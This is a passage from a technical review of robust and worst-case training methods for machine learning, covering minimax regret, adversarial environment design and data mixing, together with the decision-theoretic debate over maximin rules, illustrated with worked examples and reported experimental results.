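| Worst-case probability of the extreme event (2.2% in the data) | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Storage built (megawatt-hours) | 55.5 | 27.7 |
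| Daily cost in normal conditions (million yuan) | 0.160 | 0.146 |
| Unserved energy in extreme events (megawatt-hours a day) | 166.4 | 165.2 |

The second plan has half as much storage and costs 8.5 per cent less in normal conditions, yet leaves no more demand unserved in extreme events. The Wasserstein plan was therefore over-conservative: its extra cost gave no extra protection on the test data. On a larger network, the KL term reduced amplification from 22 to 4.5 but nearly tripled the solution time, from 22 minutes to an hour.

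### Choosing the limit

Min-max training is attractive because it doesn't require predicting how often each task will occur. Choosing a mixing share, radius or penalty, like choosing the tail share, reintroduces that prediction as a single number, and the right value can't be determined from the training data.

Shen and colleagues use the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data. They compute how far each new sample is from the original distribution and choose a radius that covers 95 per cent of the samples. This protects against errors in estimating the frequencies, but not against later changes in them, so anyone who chooses a larger radius is making an assumption about future changes. In the hundred-task example, with frequencies estimated from 1,000 sampled tasks, the same rule would give a KL radius of about 0.002 nats. The adversary could then raise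 the rare task from 1 per cent to only about 1.7 per cent.

The bootstrap also does not determine the balance between the two distances. When Shen and colleagues varied the weight on the KL term and recalibrated the radius each time, the extreme event's worst-case probability ranged from 15 per cent down to about 3.6 per cent. They adopted the 97 per cent setting because it roughly halved the probability without going to the extreme. This choice is reasonable, but the 95 per cent rule does not require it.

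Other researchers rely more on trial runs. Wang and colleagues compared penalties of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on sine curves. Panaganti and colleagues say that they have not tested their settings exhaustively and that performance in early trials often peaked at about six bins, although their main runs used ten. Trial runs can reveal a penalty so weak that the adversary collapses onto a few tasks. Researchers can use them to choose between milder settings only if the mix of test tasks resembles the tasks the learner will face.

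A radius is easier to judge when it is converted into task frequencies. Someone who runs the system may well know whether a task that now makes up 1 per cent of cases could plausibly reach 10 per cent. The formula for the KL divergence converts that shift into a radius of 0.145 nats, a figure few people could judge directly. The same radius permits a much rarer task to grow far more than tenfold, so the conversion has to be checked for the rarest tasks as well as for typical ones.

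## Scoring each task against the best achievable result

A tail share or a KL radius limits how much weight the adversary can move, but the adversary still moves it towards the tasks with the highest losses, even if no learner could do better on them. Another remedy is to have the adversary compare tasks by regret, which leaves out each task's best achievable loss:

$$\min_w \max_i \big[F_i(w) - F_i^*\big], \qquad F_i^* = \min_{w'} F_i(w').$$

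### Savage's answer to Wald

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule, minimax regret, in 1951. According to *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026), he was responding to the apparent conservatism of Wald's worst-case rule.

Wald's and Savage's rules select different decisions in Sniedovich's payoff example. The decision that always pays 3 has a regret of almost 900 in the scenario where the other pays 900. The other decision's regret is never more than 1, so Savage's rule selects it, while Wald's selects the first. The rules also give different answers for the public facility. Full protection costs 12 million dollars even when no disaster comes, which is a regret of 12 million. Having no protection costs at most 16 million, which is 4 million more than protection would have cost, so Savage's rule selects no protection. It would do so even if the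 16-million-dollar disaster were almost certain, because, like Wald's rule, it doesn't use probabilities.

### What regret changes in the hundred-task example

When the rare task has an irreducible loss of 5, scoring by regret moves the learner from $w = 1$ back to $w = 0.5$.

| Training | $w$ | Average loss | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 | 0.06 | 5.98 | 0.98 |
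| Min-max loss | 1 | 1.04 | 5 | 1 |
| Min-max regret | 0.5 | 0.30 | 5.25 | 0.25 |

Minimizing the worst regret instead of the worst loss cuts the average loss from 1.04 to 0.30 and raises the worst loss by only 0.25. But the average loss is still five times as high as under average training, because minimax regret, like minimax loss, does not account for how rarely the rare task occurs.

Regret can be combined with a tail share, which does take frequency into account. Suppose ten of the 99 common tasks, rather than the rare task, have the unavoidable loss of 5. Averaging the loss over the worst 10 per cent of tasks then selects exactly those ten, so the learner moves to $w = 0$ and the rare task gets no weight. Averaging the regret over the worst 10 per cent brings the rare task back into the tail and gives $w = 0.1$.

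Regret requires knowing $F_i^*$, and most of the practical difficulty with regret comes from estimating it. Errors in the estimate change the solution. Estimating the rare task's best loss as 4.5 instead of 5 leaves half a unit of irreducible loss in the score and raises $w$ from 0.5 to 0.75. An estimate of 5.5 lowers $w$ to 0.25.

### Solving the task to find out: AdMRL

The most direct way to estimate the best achievable result on a task is to train on it until the learner can hardly improve. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) used this approach for simulated robots that have to match a target velocity or height. Different targets have different best returns, so raw returns would be misleading about which tasks the learner handles badly.

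Their method, AdMRL, learns a model of the robot's dynamics, meaning how its state changes after each action. All the tasks share these dynamics and differ only in their reward functions, which the method knows. One round runs like this:

1. Train a policy for the current task entirely inside the learned model, without new data from the real environment (here, the full simulator).
2. Collect data with that policy, improve the model, and keep training until the policy is nearly optimal for the task.
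3. Take the difference between the returns of the final and the first policy as the regret.
4. Change the task's target in the direction that increases this regret, and start the next round there.

Step 4 requires knowing how the first policy would have changed with the target. Differentiating through all of its training would take too much computation, so Lin and colleagues use the implicit function theorem. At an optimum the slope of the return is zero, and the theorem gives the change in the policy that keeps the slope at zero when the target moves slightly.

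AdMRL trained on 10 or 20 tasks and used 0.4 or 0.8 million samples of experience. MAML used 80 million and PEARL 2.5 million, and both had lower average returns on the test tasks. This advantage is not due to the adversary alone, since AdMRL also had a dynamics model and knew the reward functions. A better comparison is with two versions of the same model-based method that drew 20 tasks at random, one from a uniform distribution and one from a bell curve. On a grid of 36 test tasks, these versions tended to overfit to moderate targets, while AdMRL had a smaller worst regret. AdMRL also did better when training used target velocities between −3 and 3 in each direction and testing used velocities up to 5.

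Solving every candidate task this way is practical for 20 tasks but not for millions. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection to FARR, another method that trains a near-optimal policy for each setting it scores.

### A second agent: PAIRED

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the best possible policy with a second learner. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. An adversary builds an environment, such as a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each try it several times. The estimated regret is

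$$\text{antagonist's best return} - \text{protagonist's average return}.$$

The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. In PAIRED, the adversary gains nothing by walling off the goal, because both agents then fail and the difference is zero. An adversary rewarded only for minimising the protagonist's return would wall it off. The PAIRED adversary earns the most from a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. If faster solutions earn more, the easiest such maze gives it the highest reward, so the difficulty rises gradually as the protagonist improves.

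Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly do as well as they can. They also prove that, when tasks have a clear line between success and failure, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a policy exists. Plain worst-case training does not guarantee this, because a single impossible maze makes the worst outcome a failure for every policy.

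In tests on mazes designed by people, PAIRED's protagonist reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials in Labyrinth and 18 per cent in Maze, which is harder. An agent trained against a return-minimising adversary reached it in 10 per cent of trials in Labyrinth and none in Maze, and one trained on random layouts failed every time. Each figure comes from 50 trials, ten for each of five training runs. In a second test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once Dennis and colleagues stopped limiting the adversary's strength, the return-minimising adversary kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task solvable.

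However, the antagonist is only a stand-in for the best policy. If a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, the estimated regret is zero, so the adversary gets no reward for building it.

### A reference model for text: DoReMi

Language models learn from many kinds of text, or domains, and some kinds are inherently harder to predict than others. An adversary that compares raw losses would favour the least predictable text. DoReMi, a method that Sang Michael Xie and colleagues published in 2023, subtracts the loss of a reference model instead:

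1. Train a small reference model on the usual mix of domains.
2. Train a second model of the same size against an adversary that gives more weight to domains where this model's loss exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the adversary's weights over the run, and train a large model on text mixed in those proportions.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mix for one with 8 billion, on The Pile, a dataset with 22 domains. The large model's average accuracy on a set of test tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the usual mix, and it reached the usual mix's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its predictions improved in every domain, including those that DoReMi had given less weight, so there was no sign of over-conservatism.

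The excess over a reference model differs slightly from regret, because the reference is not the best possible model for each domain. In the hundred-task example, if the reference is the average-trained learner at $w = 0.01$, any other $w$ does worse than the reference on either the common tasks or the rare one. The largest excess is then smallest at $w = 0.01$, where it is zero and the adversary's weights equal the true frequencies. This holds for any reference that exactly minimises the average loss, since no learner can beat it on every task. Scoring against such a reference removes the over-conservatism, but also all the extra protection for the rare task. DoReMi's gains probably depend on language models stopping training well before they reach that minimum, so a better mix can still speed up learning in all domains at once.

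### Estimates that track something else

Most successors of PAIRED don't use a second agent. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random environments (levels), scores them, and trains repeatedly on those with the highest scores. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small random changes to high-scoring ones. In both methods, the score is usually an estimate of regret based on the agent's value function, a network that predicts the return still to come. One common score, MaxMC, is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus the predicted return, averaged over the steps of an attempt. Another, positive value loss, averages how far results exceed the prediction, counting shortfalls as zero.

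These scores depend on the accuracy of the predictions. If an agent always solves a level for a return of 1 but predicts a return of 0.6, MaxMC gives a regret of 0.4, although the agent has nothing left to learn on that level.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found this kind of error in practice. They collected 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, the opposite of what a measure of regret should do. Positive value loss was so noisy that it ranked many mastered levels alongside useful ones. The team suspects that the value function was inaccurate because the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings. Training on exact regret worked well where they could compute it, so the fault lay in the estimates. An adversary using these scores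 wastes training on tasks that are already easy, which is a different problem from over-conservatism.

Rutherford and colleagues propose replacing regret with learnability, defined as $p(1-p)$ for a level that the agent solves with probability $p$. Learnability is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves, and highest at $p = 0.5$. The factor $p$ is the chance that the agent has a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is how much it can still improve.

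PAIRED's regret estimate can give the same quantity. Suppose both agents solve a maze with probability $p$, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the antagonist tries twice. The expected reward of its better attempt is $1-(1-p)^2$, and subtracting the protagonist's average reward of $p$ leaves $p(1-p)$. The estimated regret can therefore be positive even when the two agents are equally good, and it is highest where their results are least consistent.

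The team's algorithm, Sampling for Learnability, runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of each batch comes from these levels and half from new random ones. Then it repeats the search. A level in the selected fifth therefore gets about three times as much training as it would under purely random sampling, and every other level gets about half as much. Most min-max methods can increase a level's share of training by much more than this.

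Sampling for Learnability beat training on random levels, PLR and ACCEL on all four sets of environments in the study. To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found those on which each agent did worst, and tested the agent on these again so that bad luck in the first test would not count against it. Sampling for Learnability also did best on this measure. Its weakness is that it gives a score of zero to any level the agent never solves, whether the level is impossible or merely hard, so it can select a hard level only after practice on other levels has led to a first success.

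Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes misestimation as a fundamental challenge that can steer training towards tasks where the agent fails only by chance. *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) propose new approximations.

### When the highest regret cannot fall

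Even exact regret includes the difficulty of telling tasks apart, because subtracting the best achievable loss removes only the difficulty a task poses to a learner that knows which task it faces.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent scores 1 for finding it and −1 for choosing wrongly. An agent that knew which maze it was in would always score 1, but this agent can only guess and averages 0, so its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. In the ordinary mazes in the same collection, an agent can score at most 0.9, so its regret never exceeds 0.9, even if it solves none of them. The adversary therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes, half of each kind, and the agent stops learning about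 ordinary mazes. This outcome still satisfies minimax regret, because the agent's worst-case regret is already as low as possible.

A game with 64 levers shows the failure more clearly. One lever is correct, and in some levels the agent can see which. In those levels, the correct lever earns 1 point and a wrong one earns −1. When the answer is hidden, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing in a hidden level gives an average regret of about 19.7, while the worst possible regret in a visible level is 2. PLR with exact regret trained the agent almost entirely on hidden levels, and the agent then failed to pull the correct lever even when it could see which one it was.

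In a third test, simulated robots faced either a walking task or the impossible task of guessing an arbitrary action. The table shows their mean returns on undisturbed walking over ten runs.

| Training | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Minimax regret | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Minimax regret did no better here than plain worst-case training. To address this, Beukman and colleagues propose ReMiDi, which first trains for minimax regret as usual. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the levels chosen so far, removes those levels from the adversary's options, and trains again on levels the agent can tell apart from them. Each further round keeps the original guarantee on worst-case regret and, if training reaches equilibrium, never raises the worst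 regret on the remaining levels. The method requires identifying which observations could have come from earlier levels, which is easy in these games but may not be elsewhere.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause stalling, and say that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those benchmarks, one policy can do well on every level. In others, inaccurate regret estimates may have helped by keeping the adversary from settling on levels where the learner can't improve. ReMiDi would not help in the original hundred-task example. All hundred tasks have the same regret at $w = 0.5$, and the learner must use the same number for all of them, so it has no separate behaviour to improve.

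### Rare tasks that reveal the wrong goal

Ignoring a task's frequency can also be an advantage. A mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead. When a learner stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that average training can leave this error in place. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best average return. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a thousand, going to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average, so training may stop with a policy that does this. If such mazes later make up 90 per cent of those the policy faces, and it loses more than 0.5 in each, it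 loses more than 0.45 on average. By contrast, a policy within 0.01 of the best worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the best return on any mix of the same mazes.

The second result relies on the mouse seeing the whole maze, because one policy can then be optimal in every maze, and training for the rare mazes does not have to make the mouse worse at the common ones. The proof also assumes that training can include the unusual mazes and that the reward is correct in them. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments on small grid worlds, training on random levels produced the wrong goal. Regret-based methods did so less often, especially the more advanced ones, but they did not always find the policy that the theory predicts. The team also shows that maximizing plain worst-case return can fail in the same way if some mazes allow only a low return, because the adversary may then concentrate on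 those.

### When nobody knows how large the uncertainty set should be

Scoring tasks by regret leaves open how far the mix of tasks may shift. In March 2026, Kurtz and van Parys proposed globalised adversarial regret optimisation (GARO) for cases where this limit is unknown. They intended it for decisions based on machine-learning predictions, which are usually accurate but have no useful limit on their errors.

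Let $P_\gamma$ be an uncertainty set that grows with its size $\gamma$, and $f(w,p)$ the loss of decision $w$ under scenario $p$. Kurtz and van Parys define adversarial regret as

$$A(w,\gamma) = \max_{p \in P_\gamma} f(w,p) - \min_{w'} \max_{p \in P_\gamma} f(w',p).$$

The second term is the worst-case loss of a planner who knew the size in advance and prepared for exactly that size. GARO chooses the $w$ with the smallest multiplier $k$ for which $A(w,\gamma) \le k\,g(\gamma)$ at every size in a given range. The user picks $g$. Setting it to 1 limits the gap in absolute terms, and setting it to the informed planner's loss limits the gap as a percentage of that loss.

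In the hundred-task example without the extra loss, the size can be defined as the largest share that the rare task might reach, from 1 to 100 per cent.

| Training | $w$ | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| GARO, percentage gap | 0.15 | 0.029 | 0.73 |
| GARO, absolute gap | 0.38 | 0.146 | 0.39 |
| Min-max | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whatever the true limit is, the learner's worst-case loss is at most 0.136 above the informed planner's with the absolute version, and at most about 2.9 times the planner's with the percentage version. Both learners are less cautious than min-max training, but changing $g$ moves the solution from 0.38 to 0.15. The solution also depends on the range. If the rare task's share can't exceed 10 per cent, the absolute version gives $w = 0.055$. GARO therefore requires choosing a range and a way of measuring the gap, instead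 of a single size.

Plain robust optimisation guarantees a result only for scenarios inside an uncertainty set whose size is chosen beforehand. Kurtz and van Parys tested how useful that guarantee is on 25 versions of a purchasing problem with 50 items and uncertain costs. Robust plans balanced average and worst cost well only when the uncertainty set was very small. Those small sets contained none of the test scenarios, so the guarantee applied to none of them. GARO's guarantee covered the whole chosen range, and when costs followed a bell curve, most of its settings balanced average and worst cost better than the robust plans did. When costs were occasionally extreme, some of its settings had a good average cost but a higher worst cost than most other methods.

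Kurtz and van Parys also criticise Savage's rule as too optimistic. The rule minimises ordinary regret, which compares a decision with the best one for each scenario, including very favourable ones, so it may give up protection against bad scenarios to do better in good ones. In their example of choosing where to build a service hub, the regret-minimising site had a higher worst-case cost than the site chosen by trusting the forecast, at every size of error. GARO avoids this by comparing a decision's worst case with the worst cases of other decisions.

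The guaranteed gap can still be large. A large $k$ means that no single decision comes close to the informed planner at every size. GARO also has to solve a robust problem for many sizes, 100 in these experiments. This took about six seconds per problem with bell-curve costs, compared with about one second or less for the other methods. Kurtz and van Parys tested it on problems that standard solvers can solve exactly. For a neural network, each of those sizes could require a separate min-max training run just to find out how well the informed planner would do.

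## Whether judging by the worst case is a mistake

Tail shares, limits on the adversary and regret all make min-max training less cautious. That is an improvement only if the training was too cautious, and decision theorists have long disagreed about whether judging by the worst case is too cautious. They usually call this rule maximin because it selects the option with the highest worst-case payoff. The same rule is called min-max when outcomes are measured as losses instead of payoffs.

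### A job in Chicago

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that the maximin rule is irrational. He was reviewing *A Theory of Justice*, in which John Rawls used maximin to argue that people should judge a society by how its worst-off members fare. Harsanyi's main example is a New Yorker with two job offers. One is dull, badly paid and in New York. The other is much better but requires a flight to Chicago the next day, and the plane might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, so maximin selects New York, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job.

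By definition, maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes alone, so its choice can't depend on how likely those outcomes are, as long as they are possible. The argument's other premise is that a rational choice must depend on that likelihood. Suppose death has a value of 0, the Chicago job 1 and the New York job 0.99. Someone who maximises expected value takes the Chicago job if the chance of a crash is below 1 per cent. Maximin selects Chicago if a crash is impossible, but New York if the chance is one in a billion. Harsanyi calls this switch a violation of continuity.

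Min-max training has the same jump. In the hundred-task example, it gives $w = 0.5$ no matter how infrequently the rare task occurs, but removing that task from the list changes the result to $w = 0$.

The answer also depends on which improbable cases are listed. Harsanyi assumes that the New Yorker runs no risk of dying if they take the New York job. If the list includes a fatal traffic accident there, both jobs have the same worst outcome and maximin can't choose between them. He also writes that a follower of maximin could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. This holds only if the list leaves out the risks of staying indoors, such as a falling ceiling. Adding these cases makes maximin look less absurd but more arbitrary. Min-max training depends on the list in the same way. Adding a task with the loss $(3-w)^2$ to the hundred-task example moves the min-max solution from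 0.5 to 1.5 and raises the loss on each common task from 0.25 to 2.25, even if the new task almost never occurs.

Rawls objected to using probabilities that have no basis in evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. A sensible person who is offered a choice between 100 dollars if a candidate wins an election and 100 dollars if the candidate loses will take one of the bets. If they take the first, they are treating the candidate's chance of winning as at least one half. In the same way, he argued, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst case had a probability of one or nearly one.

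That figure is too high for a learner that can compromise between tasks. In the hundred-task example, the min-max solution is the one that would be best if the rare task had a probability of 50 per cent. Harsanyi's point still applies in a weaker form, because nobody who had seen that task in 1 per cent of the training problems would estimate its probability at 50 per cent.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

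Wald recommended the minimax rule for cases where a prior distribution over the possible states "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Harsanyi's traveller is not in that situation, since accident records give a fair idea of how often planes crash. Wald's rule also compares the expected loss in each state, so a known chance of a crash would be averaged into that loss instead of counting as a separate worst case. The job example is therefore strongest as an objection to using maximin when usable probabilities are available, such as the task frequencies in training data.

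Harsanyi's claim that every choice reveals a probability is harder to defend when information is missing. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Another contains 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportions. A person can win 100 dollars by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with known contents.

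No single probability fits these choices. Preferring the known urn for a bet on black implies that black has a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red implies the same for red, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

Someone who chooses by the worst case might still take one of Harsanyi's two election bets. That choice would not show that they had a probability in mind, because they might prefer a bet on a fair coin to either election bet.

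### A worst case over plausible priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the preference by giving the person a set of probability distributions, or priors, instead of one. The value of an option $f$ is its lowest expected utility over the set $C$:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

If the person thinks the unknown urn may contain anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls, a bet on black has a 30 per cent chance of winning in the worst case, and so does a bet on red. Either bet on the known urn has a 50 per cent chance. If a coin toss decides which colour to bet on in the unknown urn, the chance is also 50 per cent, whatever the urn contains. Hedging by mixing two uncertain bets can therefore be better in the worst case than making either bet alone.

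Hedging conflicts with independence, a standard axiom of expected utility. Independence requires that someone who prefers $f$ to $g$ also prefers a mixture of $f$ and any third option $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ and $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when $h$ has the same result in every state, since such an option can't hedge anything. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. They also keep the usual requirements that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the formula above represents those preferences for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all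 options.

This rule can be much less conservative than judging by the worst of all outcomes. If the traveller thinks the chance of a crash is between zero and one in 10,000, the Chicago job is worth at least 0.9999 and is the better choice. The rule selects New York only if the set includes crash probabilities above 1 per cent. In the hundred-task example, suppose the rare task's frequency is between 0.5 and 5 per cent. The worst prior is then 5 per cent, and the learner settles at $w = 0.05$. At the true frequency of 1 per cent, its average loss is 0.0115, compared with 0.0099 for average training and 0.25 for min-max training.

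The rule has the same form as DRO, with the set of priors as the uncertainty set, so the theorem gives DRO a foundation in preferences. However, the axioms don't determine the size of the set. A person can satisfy them with a set containing only one prior or with a set containing every prior, which amounts to following Wald's rule.

A set of priors can still show that some choices are plainly wrong. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set. It calls a choice subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the priors is at least as high as the alternative's lowest, which means that nobody can convince the chooser that it is wrong. When the rare task's frequency is between 0.5 and 5 per cent, $w = 0.05$ has a lower expected loss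 than the min-max solution, $w = 0.5$, under every prior, so choosing $w = 0.5$ over it is an error. The choice between $w = 0.01$ and $w = 0.05$ depends on how cautious the person wants to be, because the first has the lower expected loss if the frequency is 0.5 per cent and the second if it is 5 per cent.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that estimate each action's value with several networks and use the lowest estimate. They prove that this amounts to taking the worst case over a box, in which every action can have its lowest value at once. Suppose one network gives two actions the values 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. Choosing between the actions with equal probability has a worst-case value of 0 over the box, although its value is 5 under either network's estimates.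 Over a set that contains only the two estimates and mixtures of them, the worst-case value is 5. Using the box therefore leaves out the benefit of hedging, which the coin toss provides in Ellsberg's example.

### Compromises between the extremes

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes:

$$\alpha \times \text{worst} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best}.$$

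Hurwicz's rule with $\alpha = 1$ is Wald's rule. In Sniedovich's example, where one decision always yields 3 and the other yields between 2 and 900, Hurwicz's rule selects the second unless $\alpha$ is above about 0.999. The rule therefore avoids the most extreme caution, but like Wald's rule it ignores how often each outcome occurs, and it fails badly in the hundred-task example. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it gives $w = 0.1$ and $w = 0.9$ the same score, because both learners have a worst loss of 0.81 and a best loss of 0.01. But the first does well on 99 tasks and the second on only one, so their average losses are 0.018 and 0.80.

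Hodges and Lehmann's rule of 1952 does use the frequencies, because it minimises the average loss under a limit $L$ on the worst loss:

$$\min_w \sum_i \pi_i F_i(w) \quad \text{with} \quad \max_i F_i(w) \le L.$$

| Limit on the worst loss | $w$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.046 |
| 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

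One alternative to judging by the worst case alone is to minimise average loss while keeping the worst-case loss below a set limit. When the losses are convex, this rule has the same solutions as minimising a weighted mix of average and worst-case loss, but the person running the system may find it easier to choose a limit than a weight. The rule suits someone who trusts past frequencies enough to optimise for them, but not enough to accept an unlimited loss if those frequencies turn out to be wrong.

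The limit doesn't loosen when the worst task becomes rarer. With a limit of 0.64, the learner stays at $w = 0.2$ even if the rare task supplies only one problem in a million, and its average loss is then 0.04 instead of the 0.000001 it could reach without the limit. Accepting the higher average makes sense if a loss above 0.64 is intolerable however seldom it happens. Otherwise, Harsanyi's objection applies to the limit too. Irreducible loss can also make a limit impossible to meet, as when the limit is 0.64 and the rare task has an extra loss of 5 that no learner can remove.

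### Agents that learn to be wary of the unfamiliar

A learner can also acquire caution from experience. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, built agents that choose between two urns of ten coloured marbles. A white marble pays nothing, a green one pays 1 and a red one costs 1. The training had two stages:

1. Train 20 separate agents on urns that contain only these three colours. They learn to value familiar urns alike, but may disagree about urns with other colours.
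2. Train a top-level agent that sees the average of their estimates for each urn and how widely those estimates vary. Its training urns also contain blue marbles, which the first 20 agents have never seen.

The team then tested the combined system with yellow marbles, which were new to every part of it. One urn contained only white marbles, and the other a mixture of red, green and yellow. If blue marbles had reduced the top-level agent's reward by 1 during training, it chose the white urn more often as the number of yellow marbles rose. If blue marbles had earned it a high reward, it chose the white urn less often. In both cases, the first 20 agents' estimates varied more with more yellow marbles, which signalled to the top-level agent that the urn was unfamiliar.

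The approach also worked when an agent had to walk around a room and collect marbles. After bad experiences with blue marbles, the agent picked up fewer of the new grey ones. This caution also led it to collect slightly fewer of the green marbles it knew to be good, because avoiding both red and grey marbles made the green ones harder to reach.

The top-level agent maximises its average reward in training and never computes a worst case. Caution raises that average when unfamiliar marbles are usually bad. Harsanyi could accept this kind of caution, because it rests on evidence about how unfamiliar things tend to turn out. But the people who choose the blue marbles' reward decide whether the agent becomes cautious or reckless, and real unfamiliar situations may not resemble the ones in training.

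Grau-Moya and colleagues also argue that caution should decrease with learning. As evidence accumulates, the priors in a person's set become more alike, so the minimum over them approaches an ordinary expected value. The experiments did not measure this, but the hundred-task example can illustrate it. If the rare task supplies 1 per cent of sampled problems, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for its frequency is about 1.6 per cent after 1,000 problems and about 1.06 per cent after 100,000. A learner that prepares for the upper end would choose $w = 0.016$ in the first case and $w = 0.0106$ in the second, which is almost the same as average training. The min-max solution stays at 0.5 however much data there is, because the adversary's set never shrinks.

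### Averaging over plausible models

In offline reinforcement learning, many models of the environment may fit the learner's recordings. Most methods are deliberately pessimistic about actions that the recordings don't cover. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, first released in December 2025, average over the plausible models instead. If $J(\pi, m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$, the two objectives are

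$$\text{worst case: } \max_\pi \min_m J(\pi, m) \qquad\qquad \text{average: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_m\big[J(\pi, m)\big].$$

They first compare the two learners in a game with two slot-machine arms and 100 rounds. The recordings show that the first arm pays out half the time, but contain nothing about the second. A sufficiently pessimistic learner always pulls the first arm, and expects 50 wins. The averaging learner briefly tries the second and then commits to whichever seems better. Suppose it tries the second arm ten times and then chooses correctly. It expects 46 wins if the second arm pays out 10 per cent of the time, and 90 if it pays out 90 per cent of the time. Trying the second arm is worthwhile because a bad pull loses little and the learner can go back to the first.

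For larger problems, Ni and colleagues developed NEUBAY, which trains 100 neural-network models of the environment on the recordings and lets a learner with memory practise inside them. Each practice run uses a single model, so the learner can work out during the run which kind of environment it is in. A run stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings. With this rule, many runs lasted hundreds of steps in most tasks, while earlier methods typically stopped within 20.

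Long runs replace some of the protection that pessimism provides. When a run stops, the learner has to estimate the rewards still to come, and it tends to overestimate them for actions it has never seen. If each step discounts later rewards by 1 per cent, the estimate keeps 95 per cent of its weight after five steps, but only 13 per cent after 200. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter stopping rule that cut runs short, the average score on 12 simulated walking tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

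On those 12 data sets, the best pessimistic method scored 83.6. On nine others with narrower recordings, NEUBAY scored 64.7 against 73.3. It was also behind the best comparable methods on robot-hand tasks (21.1 against 28.1) and far behind on maze navigation (28.8 against 64.9). It had the highest mean score on seven of the 33 data sets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant.

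NEUBAY's results depended on the recorded data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 data sets with poor-quality behaviour and 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate variety, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and little variety. Averaging over models is useful only if the models are reasonably accurate, and they have little to learn from when the data lack variety.

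To isolate the effect of pessimism better, Ni and colleagues kept the rest of the method the same and subtracted a penalty from each imagined reward in proportion to how much the models disagreed. The table shows average scores, leaving out some robot-hand and maze tasks on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

| Penalty | Walking, 12 data sets | Walking, narrower recordings | Robot hand | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
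| None | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
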